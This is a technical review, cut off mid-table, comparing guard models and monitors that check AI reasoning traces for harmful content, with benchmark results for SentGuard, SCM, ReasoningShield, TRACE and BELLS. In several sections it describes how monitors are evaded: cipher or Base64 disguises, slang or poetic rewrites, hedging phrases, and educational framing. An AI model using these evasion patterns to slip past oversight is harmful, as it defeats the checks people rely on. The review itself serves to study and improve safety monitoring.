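Classifiers trained on complete text often struggle when they see only the opening. For example, a trace that opens with a warning about passport forgery can end in a refusal or in instructions, and the classifier was trained on texts that include the ending. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes to this missing text both guards' blocking of harmless content on sensitive topics and their lower reliability against jailbreaks.

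Yu and colleagues measured false alarms on StreamSafe, their test set of reasoning followed by answers. They ran each monitor after every sentence and counted a false alarm if it flagged a safe response at any point. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, which Qwen designed for complete responses, had an F1 of 95.3% when run once on each finished response, but it flagged 45.4% of the safe responses when run after every sentence. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, a version designed to score each token as it arrives, flagged 12.6%. The general-purpose model GPT-5.5 flagged only 7.4%, but it was slow to react, catching 31% of unsafe responses within two sentences.

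SentGuard, the team's own 4-billion-parameter guard model, caught 89.8% of unsafe responses within two sentences. Its average false alarm rate over five benchmarks implies a rate of about 4.8% on StreamSafe. The team trained it on complete responses and then on partial ones, with extra examples from around the point where harm first appears. A version trained without the partial responses caught 66.9% within two sentences. The team published no false alarm rates for that comparison, so some of the gain may come from flagging more responses overall. SentGuard also had an advantage because its training data came from the same source as the test set.

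SentGuard checks each sentence before releasing it. A check takes about 36 milliseconds, and a model writing up to 160 tokens per second needs at least 62.5 milliseconds to write the next ten-token piece, so the check usually finishes before that piece is ready.

### The Streaming Content Monitor and FineHarm

The Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) scores every token. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCM and its training data, FineHarm, which has 12,837 harmful and 16,245 harmless answers from ordinary language models, none of them reasoning traces.

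To get labels for single tokens, the team first had a language model label each sentence. They kept a harmful answer only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless answer only if it had none. Within each harmful sentence, software then marked content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, and function words such as prepositions as harmless. The rule is crude, since an everyday noun in a harmful sentence gets the same label as the name of a poison. The team chose it after two methods that were more sophisticated gave unreasonable labels.

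SCM comes in three sizes, all based on Qwen2.5 models. During training, one part of the network scores each token from the text so far, and another scores the whole answer once it is complete. An extra penalty links the two:

penalty = −log(1 − h + h × m)

where h is the score for the whole answer and m is the highest token score. If h is 0.9 but m is only 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If m rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. The model therefore learns to give at least one token a high score when the whole answer is harmful. After training, the team discards the part that scores whole answers.

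In use, SCM stops the answer once k tokens have exceeded the threshold. The team chose k between 1 and 10 using validation data. Increasing k from 1 to 10 raised precision from about 84% to 98% and lowered recall from about 99% to 91%.

The table shows macro-F1 on FineHarm's test set. The first two columns of results are for classifiers trained on complete answers.

| Base model | Complete answers | Partial answers | SCM on partial answers |
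|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4B | 96.4% | 93.2% | Not built |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 95.7% | 88.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98.2% | 87.8% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 92.8% | 78.6% | 97.5% |

The largest classifier's errors on partial answers were nearly all false alarms. It caught 98.4% of harmful answers but also stopped 36.8% of harmless ones. Based on FineHarm's totals, a rule that flagged every response to a harmful request would catch 98.8% of harmful answers and stop 37.5% of harmless ones. The classifier may therefore have been reacting to the topic of the request instead of how the answer handled it, although the similarity could be a coincidence. SCM of the same size stopped only 2.3% of harmless answers, so it must have used more than the topic.

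On average, SCM decided after reading 18% of an answer's tokens, and it stopped about half of harmful answers within the first 10%. Some of these stops may be premature. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses, and found that SCM and Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream tended to intervene before that point. They also tested the largest SCM on three outside benchmarks of model responses, where its F1 for the harmful class averaged 74.5%, compared with 97.2% on FineHarm. Reasoning traces differ from FineHarm's answers at least as much as those benchmarks do, so the FineHarm figures don't reliably predict SCM's performance on traces.

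### Setting one threshold for the whole sequence

A monitor that checks a trace repeatedly needs a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable over all of it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work on AI agents in which monitors that ranked cases well did not necessarily give useful first alerts at low false alarm rates.

Schirmer and colleagues propose a simple method, now known as CRC Monitor after conformal risk control, the statistical technique behind it. Their scores measure safety, so low values are bad, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold λ. To set λ, the operator collects n safe sequences and finds R(λ), the share of them that would trigger an alarm at any step. The operator then picks the largest λ that satisfies

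n ÷ (n + 1) × R(λ) + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. If k safe sequences trigger an alarm, the left side equals (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1). With 999 safe sequences and a limit of 1%, the threshold can therefore trigger at most nine alarms. With fewer than 99 safe sequences, no threshold can meet a 1% limit.

Because the method counts alarms per sequence, it accounts for the number of checks and the correlation between errors, so an operator doesn't have to work out a rate for each sentence. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate at any particular threshold may exceed the limit. It also assumes that the sequences in use resemble those in the calibration set, and it doesn't cover how much harm the monitor catches. Schirmer and colleagues give a stricter version that meets the limit for all but a chosen share of calibration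 sets, and another that limits missed harm instead of false alarms.

CRC Monitor was compared with e-valuator, a more complex method that learns how the scores of good and bad sequences differ at each step. The results are in graphs, but DeepLearning.AI's summary, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, gives approximate figures for a false alarm limit of 20%. On FineHarm, using SCM's scores, both methods caught about 99.5% of harmful answers after about 14% of the text. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, using Llama Guard's scores, CRC Monitor caught 32% and e-valuator caught 54%. CRC Monitor raised alarms earlier, after 26% of the conversation on average, compared with 55% for e-valuator.

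Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the scores, since SCM had been trained on FineHarm for this task. Calibration can limit a weak classifier's false alarms, but it can't make the classifier detect more harm. A 20% limit on false alarms would also be hard to accept if each alarm caused an interruption, because the monitor could stop one harmless sequence in five.

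### The Reasoning Safety Monitor

Monitoring during generation can also target mistakes in reasoning. The Reasoning Safety Monitor from Wang and colleagues checks for six kinds: misreadings of the task, faulty logic, calculation errors, loops, drift from the subject and premature conclusions. It does not check for harmful content, so it could pass clear and accurate instructions for making a weapon.

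The monitor is a general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash by default, with a prompt that defines the six errors. It reads each new piece along with the request and all earlier pieces, and interrupts the reasoning model at the first error. It identified the first faulty step in 92% of 600 faulty traces. On two benchmarks, it wrongly flagged 2.1% and 5.8% of correct traces, even though it had several chances to make a mistake on each one. The prompt excludes guesses and questions from the errors, which probably helps because reasoning models often try ideas that they later reject.

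The monitor runs alongside the reasoning model, so the delays do not add up as long as each check finishes before the next piece of reasoning is ready. Wang and colleagues report the monitor's effect on total response time, but not the delay per step. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 0.86 times as long with the monitor as without it. They suggest the monitor saved time by stopping some faulty reasoning early. If so, the ratio does not show how much delay the checks caused. The ratio was 1.04 under an attack that plants misleading examples in the prompt. Under another attack, which traps the model in a loop, the monitor cut the time from 428 seconds to less than 4.

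These results do not show that a monitor of this kind could check every token. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) points out that a guard model that writes out its own reasoning has to restart that reasoning at each check, which is too slow for interactive use. A classifier that produces a score in one pass avoids that delay. The Reasoning Safety Monitor also writes out a verdict at each check, but it has more time to finish because it checks only once per paragraph or 512 tokens.

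## Small guard models and general-purpose models at judging whole traces

Checking a trace only once it is finished avoids the problems of partial text and repeated checks. Most guard models still do worse on finished traces than on finished answers.

### Guard models built for answers

Before building ReasoningShield, Li and colleagues ran a pilot study to measure this difference. They gave requests from four safety datasets to four commercial reasoning models and collected 800 answers and 800 traces, about half of each set unsafe. Three AI safety experts labelled all of them. The team tested WildGuard, OpenAI's moderation service and four versions of Llama Guard, and published results for the outputs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. F1 was lower on traces than on answers in all 18 comparisons, by 0.2 to 35.2 percentage points.

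The monitors in the pilot did worse on traces than on answers, but their scores on answers were also poor. When half the items are unsafe, a monitor that flags everything gets an F1 of about 67%. Only WildGuard reached that level, and only on Grok 3's answers.

Length is one likely reason, since these guard models improved when they read long traces in short windows. But it cannot be the only one, because the average fall was largest for Claude's traces, at 24 points, and half of those were no longer than 182 tokens. Among Claude's shortest traces (up to 128 tokens), the tools caught only 4% to 36% of the unsafe ones. Li and colleagues read these traces and found that Claude often presented a harmful request as medical or workplace safety education while still including information that someone could misuse.

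Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models on TRACE and found an average F1 of 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on traces. Fourteen of the models scored highest on prompts and lowest on traces. Part of the difference between prompts and traces comes from the base rates, because about 57% of the prompts are unsafe but only 46% of the traces. Flagging everything would give an F1 of about 73% on prompts and 63% on traces. Six of the models scored below 63% on traces.

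Answers and traces are easier to compare because their base rates are almost equal. Scores fell by an average of 4.2 points from answers to traces, but the drop varied widely. Llama Guard 4 lost 12.2 points, while the five guard models with the highest trace scores lost between 1.6 and 3.0. A guard model that judges answers well can therefore judge traces nearly as well, at least on this benchmark.

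The 8-billion-parameter version of YuFeng-XGuard, a guard model from Alibaba, scored highest on traces, at 84.3%. It caught 86% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 16% of safe ones. Other guard models made more one-sided errors. Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard missed many unsafe traces, while Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models flagged many safe ones.

All 18 guard models had trouble with TRACE prompts that disguise the request in a Caesar cipher or in Base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On the traces that followed these prompts, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 fell to 38.9%, and two versions of Qwen3Guard scored zero. Both ShieldGemma models had the highest score, 55.5%. The two models also had identical scores to each other on the prompts and on the answers, as would happen if both flagged everything.

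### Separating size from training

Several of the guard models in TRACE come in more than one size. The table gives F1 on traces for these models and for two larger ones, which help separate the effects of size and training.

| Guard model | Base model | Training examples | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | Qwen3 | 2.80 million | 76.6% (0.6B) | 84.3% (8B) |
| PolyGuard | Qwen2.5 | 1.91 million | 65.9% (0.5B) | 82.6% (8B) |
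| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | 1.19 million | 71.8% (0.6B) | 75.7% (8B) |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | Undisclosed | 52.9% (1B) | 63.1% (8B) |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | 10,500 | 53.9% (2B) | 59.0% (9B) |
| NemotronGuard | Llama 3.1 | 515,000 | None tested | 77.7% (8B) |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 | Undisclosed | None tested | 50.7% (12B) |

Within each family, the larger version scored 3.9 to 16.7 points higher. The two versions of a guard model generally share their training data, so size probably accounts for most of that gain.

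Differences between families can be just as large. The 8-billion-parameter versions of YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard are both built on Qwen3, but their scores differ by 8.5 points. NemotronGuard and the larger Llama Guard 3 both started from Llama 3.1 8B, and their scores differ by 14.7 points. The smallest YuFeng-XGuard scored slightly higher than a Qwen3Guard 13 times its size, and Llama Guard 4, the largest model in the table, scored lowest. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide when choosing between guard models from different developers.

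These comparisons do not show which part of the training made the difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that YuFeng-XGuard benefited from having more training examples than Qwen3Guard, but they call the evidence suggestive rather than causal because data quality, labelling and fine-tuning also differed. Familiarity with the benchmark may also have helped, since TRACE took its unsafe prompts and risk categories from S-Eval, and five of the people who built YuFeng-XGuard also worked on S-Eval. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) warns that the language models that labelled its training data may have introduced or amplified biases. These biases could raise its score on TRACE if the models that labelled the benchmark share them.

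Qwen tested guard models on Think, a separate, hand-labelled set of outputs from reasoning models. Qwen3Guard's training data included outputs from reasoning models, labelled by a vote among larger Qwen models. The 0.6-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 83.6% in strict mode, compared with 84.0% for the 4-billion-parameter version, 68.0% for the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma and 59.3% for Llama Guard 4. On TRACE, these two Qwen3Guard models again had almost the same score, but it was about 12 points lower than on Qwen's test. Qwen's test may therefore overstate how well they would do elsewhere.

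Li and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, between their ReasoningShield models and GuardReasoner, a family of guard models that write an explanation before giving a label. At both 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the two models have the same base model and went through the same two kinds of training. The main difference is that GuardReasoner was trained on prompts and answers, while ReasoningShield was trained on traces.

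| Size | GuardReasoner | ReasoningShield |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 78.7% | 87.5% |
| 3B | 80.0% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 80.6% | Not built |

These are average F1 scores on traces from the ReasoningShield test set. Changing the training data added about 9 points, while making GuardReasoner eight times larger added less than 2. As in the test with short windows, some of the advantage may come from learning the benchmark's definitions of harm. Finding out how much comes from learning to read traces would require a test set that defines harm differently.

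### Whether the explanations find the harm

A correct label is more useful to a reviewer if the guard model also identifies the harmful passage. Only three families in TRACE explain their labels: YuFeng-XGuard, Octopus and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Wu and colleagues compared the words in each explanation with the quotations attached to the benchmark's labels. The larger YuFeng-XGuard had the best overlap score on traces, at 14.9%. In one published example, Octopus correctly labelled a prompt, a trace and an answer as unsafe, but its explanations failed to identify the evidence in any of them.

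The scores are low partly because the measure is an F1 on words, so any words in the explanation that are not in the quotation lower the score. If a 60-word explanation contained every word of a 10-word quotation, it would score 2 × 10 ÷ (60 + 10), or 29%. An accurate paraphrase that shared few words with the quotation could score close to zero.

Li and colleagues instead had people review explanations for 120 traces labelled harmful or potentially harmful. An explanation succeeded if it identified at least one passage that supported the label. ReasoningShield-3B succeeded on 89.2% of the traces, compared with 62.5% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B and 54.2% for the untrained base model. On 80 safe traces, ReasoningShield-3B never attributed a risk to harmless content, while its base model did so on 44%. This test is easier than Wu and colleagues' because one relevant passage is enough,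 but it is closer to what a reviewer needs.

### How ReasoningShield learns

ReasoningShield-1B and ReasoningShield-3B are built on Meta's small general-purpose models Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. They are trained in two stages, each on a different part of the 7,000 labelled traces.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. It uses the 4,358 traces on which all three labelling models agreed. For each one, the small model receives instructions, the user's request and the trace. The target output is an analysis from one of the labelling models, followed by the harm level. Training minimises

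loss = −log P(analysis and level | instructions, request, trace)

where P is the probability that the small model gives to the target text. The loss falls as the target becomes more probable. The small model thus learns to write out an analysis of the trace before choosing a level, in the same way as the larger models that labelled the data.

The second stage uses the 2,642 traces on which the labelling models disagreed. For these, the team has at least one analysis that reached the final label and at least one that reached a different label. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the small model to favour the first over the second:

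loss = −log σ(f⁺ − f⁻)

The scores for the preferred and rejected analyses are f⁺ and f⁻. In standard DPO, each score measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the text has become since the start of this stage. σ is the sigmoid function, which also converts a classifier's output into a number between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred analysis leads by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The model therefore changes most on the pairs where it still scores the rejected analysis higher.

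A disputed trace is especially useful for this purpose because the rejected analysis is a plausible mistake by a capable model. For example, one labelling model might label a trace safe because the trace calls a method theoretical, while the other two label it unsafe because the method is detailed enough to use. DPO trains the small model to prefer the right analysis over the mistaken one, whereas supervised fine-tuning would use only the right one.

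For the 1-billion-parameter model, both stages together gave an F1 of 86.3% on traces, compared with 76.8% for supervised fine-tuning alone with the same amount of data. The base model had an F1 of 4.2% and an accuracy of 6.1%, which is much worse than guessing, so it probably failed to produce a usable label most of the time.

Li and colleagues also applied their training to six general-purpose models in the Qwen2.5 family:

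| Size | F1 on traces | Accuracy on potentially harmful traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 80.1% | 65.4% |
| 1.5B | 84.8% | Not reported |
| 3B | 87.3% | 76.8% |
| 7B | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| 32B | 89.5% | 83.7% |
| 72B | 90.1% | Not reported |

Increasing model size from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters added 7.2 points of F1, while going from 3 to 72 billion added only 2.8. Size mattered more for the potentially harmful traces, where the model has to decide whether partial information is enough to be useful. An operator who cares mainly about step-by-step instructions may therefore gain little from a larger guard model, but one who needs to sort borderline cases could gain more.

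### Testing the claim that small beats large

Li and colleagues report a "small-beats-large" effect, in which ReasoningShield-3B outperforms much larger general-purpose models. The size of the effect depends on what the general-purpose models are told to do.

The team tested each model with two prompts. The standard prompt, from Llama Guard 3, lists 14 categories of unsafe content and calls for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". The team put the trace where an answer would normally go. In its own prompt, the team set out the benchmark's rules for the three harm levels, warned that harmless text may surround harmful content, and told the model to examine the trace sentence by sentence before choosing a level.

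The table gives F1 on the test set, averaged over five runs. It shows separate scores for traces from the four open-weight models and traces from the four commercial models. Only the open-weight models generated the training traces.

| Monitor | Open-weight, standard prompt | Open-weight, team's prompt | Commercial, standard prompt | Commercial, team's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield-3B | Not tested | 91.8% | Not tested | 81.4% |
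| ReasoningShield-1B | Not tested | 89.4% | Not tested | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 80.8% | 89.0% | 74.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% | 87.8% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24B | 73.0% | 82.8% | 60.7% | 71.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 81.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

On the open-weight models' traces, ReasoningShield-3B leads GPT-4o by 15.8 points when GPT-4o uses the standard prompt, which is the comparison in the paper's abstract. The lead shrinks to 4.0 points when GPT-4o uses the team's prompt, so about three-quarters of the original difference came from the prompt rather than from GPT-4o's ability to recognise harmful content. On the commercial models' traces, Qwen2.5-72B scores 1.1 points higher than ReasoningShield-3B.

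A prompt that improves one model's performance can worsen another's. Switching to the team's prompt lowered Gemma 3's score by 7.9 points on the open-weight models' traces and by 23.1 points on the commercial models' traces. Operators who want to use a general-purpose model as a monitor should therefore test several prompts on that model.

The team also removed parts of their prompt to see which ones helped Qwen2.5-72B. The full prompt gave an F1 of 88.0%. Without the guidance on what to disregard, such as educational or hypothetical framing, the score fell to 83.0%. Without the instructions for analysing the trace step by step, it fell to 72.3%, below the 79.3% from the standard prompt. Much of the benefit seems to come from having the model work through the text before deciding, which also makes each judgment slower.

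The small model's results follow a pattern across datasets that the averages don't show. All three monitors in the next table use the team's prompt. Some of ReasoningShield's training requests came from AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench, but none came from BeaverTails or JailbreakBench.

| Source of requests | Author of traces | ReasoningShield-3B | Qwen2.5, 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | Open-weight models | 94.5% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
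| SALAD-Bench | Open-weight models | 94.0% | 90.1% | 87.8% |
| BeaverTails | Open-weight models | 90.4% | 86.4% | 89.4% |
| JailbreakBench | Open-weight models | 92.3% | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| AIR-Bench | Commercial models | 86.7% | 83.3% | 79.7% |
| SALAD-Bench | Commercial models | 84.8% | 85.5% | 83.7% |
| BeaverTails | Commercial models | 64.6% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| JailbreakBench | Commercial models | 76.2% | 79.5% | 77.3% |

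ReasoningShield-3B leads in all four rows where it had trained on traces by the same models. Where both the requests and the models that wrote the traces were new to it, both general-purpose models did better, by as much as 10.8 points. Each row covers at most a few hundred traces, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the pattern is what one would expect from a specialised model tested on data unlike its training data. The pattern matters in practice because operators will often need to monitor models newer than the guard model.

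All three monitors score lower on the commercial models' traces, but the base rates may differ, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean those traces are harder to judge. Comparisons within a row avoid this problem.

ReasoningShield's wins over larger models also don't show that large models are unnecessary, because it was trained on labels and analyses from Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Small 3.1 and Gemma 3. A vote among those three had an F1 of 93.0% on the pilot data. ReasoningShield learned to imitate their combined judgments well enough to beat each of them on familiar traces, which makes it an efficient way to use large models.

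### Where ReasoningShield makes mistakes

ReasoningShield-3B correctly identified 98.9% of harmful traces and 89.6% of safe ones, but only 81.7% of potentially harmful ones. According to Li and colleagues, heavy hedging such as "theoretically speaking" can lead it to treat a risky trace as safe, and it sometimes flags educational discussions of sensitive subjects. About 94% of its flags for prohibited items such as weapons and drugs were correct, compared with 79% for sexual content and 81% for violence, where it tends to flag borderline fiction.

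In one of ReasoningShield-3B's published errors, a user asked for humorous comparisons between a patient's symptoms and fictional characters. The reasoning model compared someone with a headache to Shrek because he is "not very bright", and ReasoningShield-3B judged the trace safe. Li and colleagues call the comparison demeaning and attribute the error to missing cultural knowledge, but other reviewers might not consider the trace harmful.

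The team also tried to disguise harm in the trace itself. They rewrote 100 risky traces in five ways, including substituting slang for sensitive words, inserting random characters and changing the style to academic or poetic prose. On the resulting 500 traces, ReasoningShield-3B had an F1 of 93.2% and Llama Guard 4 had 50.0%. Every trace was risky, so false positives were impossible, and these scores correspond to recall of 87.3% and 33.3%. A complete test would also include harmless traces with the same changes, to check whether the small model flags text just because it is strange.

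ReasoningShield-3B's advantage over general-purpose models disappears on ordinary answers. Its average F1 on samples from two answer benchmarks was 85.0%, compared with 85.5% for GPT-4o and 87.0% for Qwen2.5-72B. It still did better than WildGuard, which scored 80.1%, even though one of the two benchmarks was WildGuard's own.

### A second test of the same models

*GuardTrace-VL*, which introduces a competing guard model for text and images, reports another test of ReasoningShield-3B in its supplement. The test uses 2,000 items from the ReasoningShield test set, but each monitor judges the request, trace and answer together. The GuardTrace-VL team revised some labels to fit this broader task.

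| Monitor | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield-3B | Guard model trained on traces | 90.7% |
| GuardTrace-VL-3B | Guard model trained on traces and answers | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | General-purpose model | 86.4% |
| WildGuard, 7B | Guard model trained on prompts and answers | 81.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | Guard model trained on prompts and answers | 66.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Guard model trained partly on traces | 62.4% |
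| Qwen2.5, 3B | General-purpose model | 55.3% |

ReasoningShield-3B comes first again, with a small lead over GuardTrace-VL-3B. The GuardTrace-VL paper attributes this lead to ReasoningShield-3B's training on requests from AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench. However, ReasoningShield-3B was just as accurate on the BeaverTails and JailbreakBench items, at about 91% on both, so familiar requests do not fully explain the result. Training on the three-level definitions may have helped it more, but GuardTrace-VL-3B was trained on very similar ones.

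Small models seem to need examples before they can do this task, while large models can do much of it from instructions alone. With only a prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did little better than guessing, but the 32-billion-parameter one came within 4.3 points of ReasoningShield-3B.

The supplement also reports F1 scores, but some of them cannot have been calculated for the unsafe label. Llama Guard 4 has a reported accuracy of 73.75% and an F1 of 82.31% on the 560 BeaverTails items. Together, those figures would require about 342 correctly flagged items, but only 214 items are unsafe. The F1 was probably calculated for the safe label. Qwen3Guard's reported F1 of 50.4% has the same problem, so accuracy is a more reliable basis for comparing these models.

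The GuardTrace-VL paper separately compared a larger general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, with human experts on 150 items from the paper's own test set of text and images. The model agreed with the experts on 96.0% of the items. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a capable general-purpose model can come close to expert labels when the task and definitions are clear.

### Comparisons on prompts and answers

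Research on prompts has produced stronger evidence in favour of general-purpose models. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared six general-purpose models with five specialised products on their BELLS benchmark, which has 990 plainly worded prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. The general-purpose models received a simple instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

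Half of the BELLS score measures how well a system avoids false alarms on benign prompts. A quarter measures how well it catches plainly worded harmful prompts, and a quarter how well it catches disguised ones. A system that never flagged anything would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926, and all six general-purpose models scored above all five products. The best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820, just below the lowest-scoring general-purpose model, Mistral Large, at 0.825.

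The title refers to the "bitter lesson", the idea in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that recognising many kinds of misuse requires broad capabilities. They found that some products responded to the wording of known jailbreaks rather than to harmful content. LLM Guard, for example, caught almost none of the plainly worded harmful prompts.

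The choice of products weakens the case against specialised classifiers in general. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are mainly meant to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions, not plainly worded harmful requests. NeMo, the best of the "specialised" products, uses a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, with extra instructions. Llama Guard 4, which is designed to recognise harmful content, was tested only on plainly worded prompts. It caught 80% of requests about malware and hacking and 70% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while GPT-4 caught 97% and 100%. In the expert advice category, however, Llama Guard 4 caught 47% of requests and GPT-4 only 30%.

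*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a newer version of the benchmark, gives a different result. It tested 33 systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The best specialised systems and the best general-purpose models both caught 93% to 96% of harmful prompts and answers, with no significant difference between the two groups, but the specialised systems were faster. General-purpose models had the higher median detection rate on three of the four jailbreak datasets, while two dedicated detectors did best at finding injected instructions.

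Waibl and colleagues note that these results are not what one would have expected from the bitter lesson. Within a family of general-purpose models, more capable versions did not reliably catch more harm, although newer or larger ones raised fewer false alarms. The difference from the 2025 result is probably due in large part to the wider choice of specialised systems, but the datasets also changed, so the two sets of scores cannot be compared to measure progress.

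BELLS-O may also favour small classifiers by leaving out borderline content. Its prompts are all clearly harmful or clearly benign, while about 15% of the traces in the ReasoningShield test set are only potentially harmful, and larger models had their greatest advantage on those traces. Neither version of BELLS includes reasoning traces, so their results are better evidence of how the choice of competitors affects a comparison than of which monitor to use on a trace.

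### Whether smaller classifiers would be enough

If training matters more than size, a monitor might work with fewer than a billion parameters. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) introduces LeanGuard, an encoder classifier with 395 million parameters that outputs a label without an explanation. After training on a quarter of the available data, it came within 0.6 F1 points of GuardReasoner-1B, which had trained on all of it. LeanGuard did better with the full data.

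The two models differ in architecture and earlier training, so this comparison alone does not show that explanations are useless. The LeanGuard team therefore also trained the same base model with and without explanations, and based their main conclusion about accuracy on that test. They note that an explanation can help a human reviewer even when it doesn't change the label.

The result may not carry over to reasoning traces. Most of the public benchmarks the team used have short texts or put the decisive content near the beginning, so LeanGuard needed to read only a little. In a trace, harmful details can appear after hundreds of tokens of harmless planning. TRACE includes no encoder classifiers, and removing the step-by-step analysis lowered Qwen2.5-72B's score on traces by 15.7 points. But Qwen2.5-72B was prompted, and a model trained to give labels directly might not need the analysis.

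### When the definition of harm changes

Editing the prompt is enough to redefine harm for a general-purpose model, but it may not be enough once the model has been trained on one classification task. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 models to give one-token verdicts on conversations about cyberattacks. They found two ways in which the trained models failed to apply a new definition.

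The first is "overflowing", where the model applies a broader rule than the prompt describes. After training on cyber harm, a model also flagged requests about chemical weapons and misinformation, even though the prompt covered only cyberattacks. This could be useful in a general safety filter but would cause false alarms in a system that sends each kind of harm to a different team.

The second is "sticking", where the model keeps doing its old task. When the prompt asked whether the user was French, the trained model continued to answer "yes" for conversations about cyber harm, though it had answered such questions correctly before training. Sticking occurs when the new conversations closely resemble the training data, as they usually do when an operator revises a policy for an existing product.

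Performance stayed the same when Martin and Roger paraphrased the original prompt or asked for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0. The model's score on a standard test of instruction following also barely changed, from 85.4% before the training to 85.6% after it. Neither check revealed the problem, so an operator would have to test the new definition on examples that the old and new rules treat differently.

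Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the original task. Developers who add this training can therefore keep much of a general-purpose model's flexibility. Martin and Roger did not test ReasoningShield or the guard models in TRACE, and most of their experiments used one family of models. Their results are still a reason to doubt that editing a fine-tuned guard model's prompt will have the intended effect.

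### The age of the models compared

The four general-purpose models in the ReasoningShield comparison came out between May 2024 and March 2025, so they were roughly two years old by December 2026. Much stronger models are now available, and some cost less to run than GPT-4o did. The finding that a 3-billion-parameter guard model could match or beat GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B is still useful evidence about training, but it does not show that the same guard model would beat a current general-purpose model.

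None of the three newer studies discussed here compares a small guard model with a general-purpose model from late 2026 on whole traces. TRACE dates from 2026 but includes no general-purpose models. The closest is gpt-oss-safeguard, which scored 79.6% on traces, below the larger versions of YuFeng-XGuard and PolyGuard. BELLS-O includes general-purpose models from 2026 but no traces. Yu and colleagues compared SentGuard with GPT-5.5, but they checked the text after every sentence instead of judging whole traces.

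Replacing only the general-purpose models would instead put ReasoningShield at a disadvantage. Its base models date from September 2024, and the models that labelled its training data are about as old. A developer could now start from a better small model and use more accurate labels. The traces would need replacing too, because all eight reasoning models in the test set are now old, and ReasoningShield-3B did worst on unfamiliar requests to models whose traces it had not seen in training.

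## Predicting a harmful answer from the reasoning

Predicting whether the answer will be harmful is a different task from labelling the trace, because the correct label depends on text the model has not written yet. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) gives an example where the two labels differ. In response to a harmful request, a reasoning model writes in its trace that the task is illegal and that it should not respond, but then gives harmful instructions in its answer.

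### Regenerating the answer after every sentence

Chan, Yong and Bach gave harmful prompts from three safety benchmarks (StrongReject, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench) to five open-weight reasoning models. Three were different sizes of s1.1, a family trained on 1,000 science and mathematics examples, and two were small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. None had received further safety training after learning to reason, so they often complied.

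The team cut each trace off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model write a new answer from each shortened trace. The benchmark's automated evaluator then labelled every answer safe or unsafe. A trace of 33 sentences gave 33 examples. For the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model, the 313 StrongReject prompts produced 10,263 examples with up to 500 tokens of reasoning each.

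For each example, the team recorded the activations in the model's last layer at the final token of the shortened trace. They used principal component analysis to reduce these thousands of numbers to the 50 combinations that vary most across the training examples. They then used logistic regression to learn one weight for each combination, and the probe converts the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1.

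The text monitors received the request and the trace. ModernBERT learned to predict the label from this text, using the same training examples as the probe. GPT-4.1-nano, a small general-purpose model, received instructions but no training examples. The team also ran each benchmark's evaluator on the trace as if it were an answer, assuming that a harmful trace leads to a harmful answer.

The table gives F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model on prompts held out of training. The scores are for predicting safe answers because these are the rarer class here. The last row is calculated from the benchmarks' base rates.

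| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 69.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
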